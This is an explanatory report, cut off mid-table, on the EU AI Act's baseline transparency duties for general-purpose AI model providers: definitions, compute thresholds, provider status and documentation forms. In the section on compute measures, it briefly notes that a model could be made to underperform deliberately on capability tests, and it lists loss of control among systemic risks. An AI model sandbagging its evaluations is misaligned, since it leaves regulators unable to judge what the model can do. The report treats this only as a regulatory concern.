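# Minimum transparency and safety obligations for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

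## What does the AI Act ask of every general-purpose AI model?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are usable products such as chatbots, exam-scoring software or tools that sort job applications. A shorter part, Chapter V, covers general-purpose AI models, the adaptable models that developers train once and that many different products then use. The provider of such a model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, has a set of baseline duties. Apart from some exemptions for open-source models, these duties are the same for a small text generator as for one of the most capable models in existence. They also apply to companies outside the EU that supply the EU market.

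Most of the baseline duties require providers to record information and pass it on. Only providers of models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

### Models and AI systems

Suppose a developer trains a language model, a program that learns to write by processing a very large body of text, and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm buys access, adds instructions for scoring applicants and a screen where recruiters upload CVs, and sells the result to employers as a recruitment tool. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the recruitment tool is an AI system that contains it.

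The Act's definitions make the same distinction. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. In it, Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

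*Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes models as components of AI systems and not as systems in their own right (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains on its help desk for the Act that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

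Each company's duties depend on its role. The developer in the example is the provider of the model. It would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to do the training, or if it gave the model away, so long as it supplied the model under its own name in the course of a commercial activity. The software firm is the provider of the recruitment tool. It is also a downstream provider, meaning a company further along the supply chain that builds the developer's model into its own AI system. The employer, which uses the tool, is a deployer and has no duties under Chapter V. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that runs a public chatbot on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system.

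### Why the model has rules of its own

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, places heavy requirements on high-risk uses, and places light duties or none on most other products. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A firm that makes such software will therefore have to meet requirements such as those on risk management, quality management and cybersecurity.

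The firm cannot do so from its own knowledge alone, because it did not choose the model's training data or run the developer's tests, and it may not know which kinds of text the model handles badly. The developer has that information, but might have commercial reasons to withhold it if the law did not require disclosure. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page gives this dependence as the reason for the model rules, because downstream providers need to understand a model well both to integrate it and to fulfil their own legal obligations. The recital's remedy is "proportionate transparency measures".

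Sorting by use also works poorly for a model that has no single use. The same language model could be used in both the recruitment tool and a program that suggests recipes, and only the recruitment tool would be high-risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, says the original framework was built around AI systems and their context, and that lawmakers added a parallel regime for models while the bill was in progress.

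Two other concerns are about the model itself, whatever product it ends up in. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules points out that developers usually train these models on vast amounts of data, some of which may be copyrighted. It adds that some models may pose risks large enough to affect the EU market as a whole.

### The four duties

Article 53(1) contains the core of the baseline. On the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text in force since July 2026, the four duties are these:

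- The provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- The provider must give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations.
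- The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting the reservations by which rightsholders keep their works out of text and data mining.
- The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 53(3) requires providers to cooperate, as necessary, with the Commission and national authorities when those bodies exercise their powers under the Act. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from some of these duties, but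 they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Three of the four duties in Article 53(1) therefore require disclosure, each to a different audience. The provider has to give authorities the technical file only when they ask for it, but, as the European Commission reads the law, it must offer downstream companies their information without waiting for a request. Only the training-data summary goes to the public. The fourth duty, to have a copyright policy, governs how the provider gathers data. Article 53 does not set a level of accuracy, reliability or safety that a model must reach, so a provider that records a poor test result in its documentation has still met the duty to record it.

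"Transparency" also has a second meaning in the Act. Article 50 sets separate rules on what the users and audiences of certain AI systems must be told. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must now tell people that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes must carry a label. The baseline for general-purpose models covers what regulators, business customers and the public learn about how the developer made the model and what it can do.

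### The two tiers

Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must meet all the baseline obligations and some additional ones. The Act uses training compute, the total computation used to train a model, as a rough guide to which models belong in that tier. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The Commission normally regards a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

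| | Baseline | Systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Providers of all general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with partial relief for open-source models | Providers of the most capable or influential models, including open-source ones |
| What they owe | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy, a training-data summary, cooperation with authorities and, for non-EU providers, a representative in the EU | All baseline duties, plus notification to the Commission, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
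| Who sees the result | Authorities see the technical documentation on request; downstream providers receive their own information; the public sees the training-data summary | Mainly the AI Office, with national authorities receiving incident reports where appropriate; the Commission must publish a list of the models in this tier |

A baseline provider has to describe its model, while a provider in the higher tier also has to look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm and act on what it finds. The European Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

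Article 53 is short, and providers rely on several other documents to apply it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, explain which models and companies the Commission thinks the rules cover. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and it describes concrete measures for meeting the duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Unlike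 the Code, the template for the training-data summary is mandatory.

Signing the Code changes how a provider can prove that it complies, but not its obligations. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) appears. Unlike following the Code, following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

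### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers over model providers, including the power to fine them, began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office offered to work closely with companies that had signed the Code, and promised not to treat them as having broken their commitments if they had not yet carried out all of them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

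Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the deadline depends on when each model first became available in the EU, one company can have two models on sale under different deadlines. For example, a company could lawfully wait until the summer of 2027 to publish a training-data summary for a model it released in July 2025, even though it needed one from the start for a model it launched in September 2025.

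The EU first amended the Act in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and left the four duties in Article 53(1) unchanged. It amends nothing between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6), where all the articles that set duties for model providers fall. None of the eight changes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's list of priorities for companies, alters those duties either.

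The amendment to Article 56(6) changes only the legal standing of the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. It still assesses whether a code is adequate, and providers can still rely on one it finds adequate. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot.

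The European Parliament and Council postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were not ready on time. For the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. These delays affect the rules for general-purpose models less, because the Code of Practice serves in place of a standard until one exists, and the AI Office was already in place as supervisor.

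In the recruitment example, if the language model reached the EU market after 2 August 2025, its developer must already give the software firm the information it needs to comply with the Act. Because of the postponement, the high-risk requirements for which the firm mainly needs that information do not apply to its tool until December 2027.

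## Which models and companies are covered?

The developer in the recruitment example has baseline duties only if its language model legally counts as a general-purpose AI model and the developer is the provider that placed the model on the EU market. The Act defines these terms in words. The figure of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

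The definition has five elements:

- It covers AI models, "including" those that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. The word "including" makes this an example and not a condition. Under the EU AI Act's Recital 97, unsupervised and reinforcement learning are typical training methods too.
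- The model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
- The route to market makes no difference. The definition applies equally to a model that customers download and to one that they reach through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another.
- It must be possible to integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Nobody needs to have done so yet.
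- Models that serve only research, development or prototyping fall outside the definition until their developer places them on the market.

The research exception can end as soon as a researcher uploads a model to a public repository. The Commission counts a first upload as a way of placing a model on the market, although the Act also requires that the supply be part of a commercial activity. A position paper, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), adds that a demonstration of research results on a website can count as an AI system, which is subject to a different set of rules.

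Most cases depend on a model's generality and competence, but the Act has no scale for measuring either. The closest it comes is Recital 98, under which a model should count as having both if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers it adjusts as it learns) and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the Act's definition contains no specific criteria that a company could check its own model against. The Commission also considered it unfeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to perform, because models and their uses vary so much.

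### The Commission's working test

Under the European Commission's test, a model is general-purpose if its training uses more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text, including computer code, or as audio), or images or video from text. A developer knows or can estimate whether its model meets both conditions.

The figure of 10²³ ties the test to Recital 98 because it is about how much compute developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In the Commission's view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video models usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that generate from text because their output can be so varied.

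The test is only indicative, and the facts about a particular model can override it in either direction. Most of the European Commission's examples are models that fall outside the rules despite being trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Some of these only transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or compose music from lyrics. Each passes the test, but is not general-purpose if it can competently do only that one task. A chess program or weather model trained with the same compute fails the test itself, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. By contrast, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of internet text is likely to be general-purpose.

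A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks. The Commission calls such cases exceptional and gives no example. Its only example of a language model below the threshold was trained with 10²² FLOP and cannot perform a wide range of tasks, so it meets neither the test nor the definition.

The Commission first proposed a lower threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, reports that the draft treated 10²² FLOP and the ability to generate text or images, taken together, as a rebuttable presumption. The final text raises the threshold and uses the softer term "indicative criterion". The Commission explains in a footnote that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of the models behind the draft figure purely for research. It decided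 that these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, and the typical figure was higher without them. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that fewer models will presumptively qualify as a result.

The language condition has also drawn criticism. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) objects that the Commission has resolved an ambiguity in the Act in a way that leaves out powerful biological models. ESM3 generates proteins and does not communicate in human language, so on the ordinary reading of "generate language" it fails the test however much compute its developer used. It could still qualify under the exception for general models that fail the test, but only if the Commission accepted that different tasks within biology amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". CERRE objects more broadly that one-dimensional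 numerical thresholds depart significantly from the technologically neutral approach on which lawmakers originally built the Act.

### Estimating training compute

For a common type of large language model, the dense transformer, the European Commission gives this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. About two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model processes the token, and about four more happen when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter.

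Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission would presume that the model is general-purpose. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on the same data takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the final threshold of 10²³ for that presumption. The smaller model would need about 17 trillion tokens to cross it. Both models would have been above the draft threshold of 10²².

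The table sets these two examples beside three real but unnamed models from the annex to the guidelines.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Second example | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
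| Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |

Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but only Model C is above the compute threshold, because its developer trained it on far more data. The compute test and Recital 98 can therefore give different results. Model A seems to be general-purpose under the recital, because it has well over a billion parameters and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are arguably "a large amount of data", but it does not seem to be under the compute test.

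A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, just over a thousand of these chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in a week.

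Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP is not expensive by industry standards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the cost at roughly $7 million. At the same rate, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $70,000, not counting staff or failed experiments.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if the developer judges the result to be accurate to within 30 percent. For a model near the threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the estimate and the true figure can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold. The true figure for Model C, for example, could be as low as 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

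Developers also count computation differently for the two thresholds. For the baseline, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold, it must also count other computation, including what it used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless that data is publicly accessible. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, it must count the computation used for all 100.

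### The 10²⁵ threshold

Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notification can be due before training starts.

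The provider may argue that its model does not belong in the tier, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason. The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the tier if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP shortly after Google released its video model Veo 2. It estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and it has projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one covers previous-generation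 models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Models above 10²³ FLOP are harder to count. Epoch AI tracks them as "large-scale models", but its explorer can show only those whose compute Epoch can estimate, and the estimates depend on what developers publish.

### Who is the provider, and when is a model on the market?

The provider is whoever places the model on the EU market under its own name, even if a contractor trained it. When a developer uploads its model to an online repository, the European Commission regards the developer as the provider, not the company that runs the repository. When several organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

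"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. The Act defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A developer can supply a model through an API, a download, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own servers. A developer that offers its model only as part of a public chatbot or mobile app has also placed the model on the market.

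Some models reach the EU indirectly. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which sells a product containing it in France. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is, and the American developer is normally the model's provider. The developer can avoid being the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU. If the Canadian firm then sells the product in France anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider and has to document the model.

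Even if a model never leaves the company that built it, the European Commission counts it as on the market when the company's own use of it is "essential" to what the company supplies to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trained its own large language model and used it to decide claims would therefore probably be a provider, while a manufacturer that used its own model only to summarise internal meetings probably would not.

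Other cases are less clear because the guidelines don't define "essential". For example, a software company might use an unreleased model to write much of the code in the products it sells. The legal basis for covering unreleased models is also weaker, since the Act's definition refers to the "supply" of a model, and a company that keeps its model to itself does not obviously supply it to anyone. The Court of Justice could read the Act more narrowly than the Commission does.

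### When does a company that modifies a model become a provider?

Many companies fine-tune another developer's model by training it further on their own data. Under the Act, this can produce a new model, but the Act does not state when the company becomes that model's provider. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

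For the 3-billion-parameter model above, the threshold is a third of 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the company would have to train the model on more than a third of the original 10 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 trillion, to exceed it. If the software firm in the recruitment example fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions, it would remain a downstream provider, because it would use only 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute.

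If a company modifies a model and neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original, the limit for its own compute is a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit for an ordinary model has duties only for the modification, so it must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. If the original has systemic risk and the company exceeds that limit, the modified model is also classed as having systemic risk, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

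The rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. When the original provider updates the model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider must keep the existing documentation up to date.

Very few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute of the main training run, and the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after the main run. If a separate company had done that work, it would have used a quarter of the original compute, which is still under the limit.

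Yet small amounts of further training can have large effects. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A company could therefore change a model substantially without becoming its provider. In that case, nobody has a duty under Article 53 to document the change, although the company may have duties for the AI system it builds. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

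A more direct approach would be to compare the model's behaviour before and after it is modified. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by measuring differences in capabilities or in individual answers. It also describes an indirect approach that, like the one-third rule, relies on proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning.

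### Is compute a good measure?

Compute thresholds determine, at least provisionally, whether a model is general-purpose, whether it is in the systemic-risk tier and whether a company that modifies it becomes a provider. Most of the debate about such thresholds concerns dangerous capabilities in the largest models. Some of those arguments do not apply to the threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, which is meant to identify models that can do many different things.

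Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it cheaply before training, without testing anything. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. An early estimate is useful for the baseline obligations as well as for the higher tier. Before gathering training data, when there is no finished model to test, a developer needs to know whether it must have a copyright policy.

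Compute also partly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Erben and colleagues show this pattern in data on 231 language models. They also report that compute helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. This limitation matters less for the baseline, because average performance is closer to the Act's concept of generality than skill at any one task.

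The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Cohere, which develops models and so has a stake in the rules, published a short version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). It suggests thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

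One reason for the uncertainty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the European Commission does not require its developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies distillation as a way for capable models to stay below regulatory thresholds.

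*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, shows how large the effect can be. It proposes measuring generality directly, with test questions graded by difficulty in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in each area is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and its overall score is the average of the four. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 3.68, while Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, with about 58 times as many parameters, scored 3.73. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.85, compared with 2.35 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

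These results show that compute is a poor guide to how models rank, but they don't show that distilled models fall below the baseline threshold. By the Commission's formula, a 7-billion-parameter model crosses 10²³ FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than any language model in the guidelines' annex used. A 1.5-billion-parameter model crosses it after about 11 trillion. A distilled model with several billion parameters will therefore usually be above the threshold. Models with around a billion parameters or fewer are the most likely to fall below it, and they will matter more as small models improve.

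Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer can use a lot of computation to generate good training data and then need less to train a model on it. The broader count for the systemic-risk tier includes part of that initial computation, but the narrower count for the baseline appears to exclude it. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition of what counts will encourage developers to choose methods that meet its wording but not its purpose.

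Developers and users can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when they run it, such as by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The paper also notes that the gains tend to level off unless researchers do substantial work to extend them. Counting this computation toward the threshold would create a new problem, because a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it.

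Erben and colleagues reply that such techniques are the responsibility of downstream users, so a threshold for developers should count them only when developers build them into training. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but training compute is still a weaker indicator of what a model can do than it used to be. It is less certain how far this applies to the baseline, because the evidence comes mainly from large models, and making a small model better at hard problems is not the same as widening the range of tasks it can perform.

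Any fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, for two reasons. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models will fall below 10²³ FLOP. Computation also gets cheaper, by about 1.35-fold a year according to a figure cited by Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the cost of reaching the threshold would halve in a little over two years, bringing in developers with smaller budgets. Heim and Koessler point out that the first trend is a reason to lower a threshold and the second is a reason to raise it.

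Defenders of compute thresholds respond to Hooker mainly by claiming less for the thresholds. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Erben and colleagues add that the threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate one that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP.

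Both replies work better for the systemic-risk tier than for the baseline. When a model crosses 10²³ FLOP, the duties apply straight away without closer examination, and the provider must decide for itself whether an exception fits. A general-purpose model below that threshold is also harder to find. Baseline providers do not have to notify the Commission of their models, so it would have to learn of them in some other way, such as through a complaint from a downstream company.

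Mistakes at the lower threshold do less damage, however. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that restrict what developers may do, which need careful cost-benefit analysis, from process rules such as registration, for which a rough threshold often has little downside. The baseline duties are closer to process rules, but complying with them costs more than registering, so a small developer that the test wrongly includes has good reason to use the exception for narrow models.

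Testing models directly would still require a threshold. Burden and colleagues find that a score of about 4.0 fits common intuitions about which models are general-purpose. But by the averages they report, Llama-3.1-405B (3.73) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.90) would fall short, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters (4.13) would qualify. Developers could also deliberately make a model underperform. For the systemic-risk tier, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a set of capability benchmarks with safeguards against such underperformance and updates every six months. The European Commission has kept open the option of using benchmarks for the baseline as well, and says it will keep looking for criteria that smaller companies could apply relatively easily.

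## What must providers document, and who sees it?

The provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it for two audiences. Article 53(1)(a) requires a technical file for the AI Office and national authorities. Article 53(1)(b) requires information for downstream providers, such as a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model. The two sets of documents overlap, but the authorities' file contains much more about how the provider trained the model.

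### The technical file for authorities

Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical file. Section 1 of the list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page reproduces, applies to all providers. It starts with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, the types of AI system that can contain it, the rules on acceptable use, the release date and methods of distribution, the architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output, and the licence. The provider must then explain how it developed the model, including:

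- the design of the model and of the training process, with the main choices and the reasons for them
- the data for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and quantity, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and biases
- the training compute and training time
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption, which the provider may work out from the computing resources it used.

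The provider must supply this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The developer of a small text generator may therefore write somewhat less than the developer of a frontier system, but the annex does not specify how much less.

The Act is also unclear about evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) requires the file to include them, but Section 1 of the annex has no item for them. Only Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of evaluation methods and results. A baseline provider that has evaluated its model should therefore presumably include the results, but it has little guidance on how detailed they must be. Whether it must run evaluations at all is a separate question.

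The Commission can amend the annexes through delegated acts as technology develops. It can also prescribe how providers measure compute and energy use, so that authorities can compare the figures.

### The information for downstream providers

Annex XII, which sets the minimum for downstream providers, is shorter. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, it repeats most of the general description and adds practical details: how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, which software versions it needs, what tools or instructions a customer needs to integrate it, and how much input and output it can handle at once. For data, it requires only information such as the type, origin and curation methods, meaning how the developer cleaned and filtered the material. It does not list compute, energy use, accuracy, bias tests or evaluation results.

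Covering every item in Annex XII may not be enough, because Article 53(1)(b) also requires the information to enable customers to understand the model and comply with the Act. For example, a provider that knows its model often misreads dates might have to tell a customer whose product depends on reading them correctly, even though the annex has no item for known weaknesses.

### One form, three readers

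The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines both lists in a Model Documentation Form. Signatories commit to recording at least the information in the form, though they may use a different layout. The form has separate columns beside each item for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. The table shows how the form divides the main items among these three readers.

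| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy, suitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
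| Design of the training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type and origin of data, curation methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
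| Training time | In days | Range only | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results | No field | No field | No field |

The form's parameter ranges are so wide that a downstream provider might learn only that a model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. This is arguably less than Annex XII requires, since the annex lists the number of parameters, not a range. The form also leaves out evaluation results, even though Article 53(1)(a) mentions them. Under the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider that only fills in the form takes some legal risk.

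The form's recommended lengths total about 3,000 words, ranging from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. Gathering the facts could take much longer than writing the answers, especially if a developer did not keep records of its data or rented its computing power. If a cloud company does not supply the figures needed to estimate energy use, the provider may enter "N/A" and state what information it lacks.

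Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market, and must update it when relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model. They must also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, so an authority investigating an old product can see what the provider had recorded at the time.

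Downstream providers can request information beyond their part of the form if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories to the Code must publish contact details for such requests and promise to answer within a reasonable time, at most 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This deadline comes from the Code, not Article 53, so it does not apply to providers that have not signed.

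National authorities request documentation through the AI Office. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task, and sets the deadline. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation but does not require it.

### Trade secrets and providers outside the EU

Trade secrets can limit what a downstream provider receives, because the duty to inform these companies under Article 53(1)(b) does not override the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. A developer could therefore refuse to describe a filtering method that gives it an advantage over competitors. Article 53(1)(a), which covers disclosure to authorities, contains no such exception. Authorities must instead keep what they receive confidential under Article 78, and the Code adds that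 they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

A developer outside the EU must appoint its authorised representative in writing, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. The representative stores the file, and under *Article 54* the authorities may contact it as well as, or instead of, the developer. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaching the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why.

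### What the recruitment firm still needs to know

From December 2027, the firm that sells the recruitment tool will have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes what suppliers may need to share for each of several requirements. The table compares some of these proposals with the minimum in Annex XII.

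| The firm's duty | What it may need from the developer | What Annex XII provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
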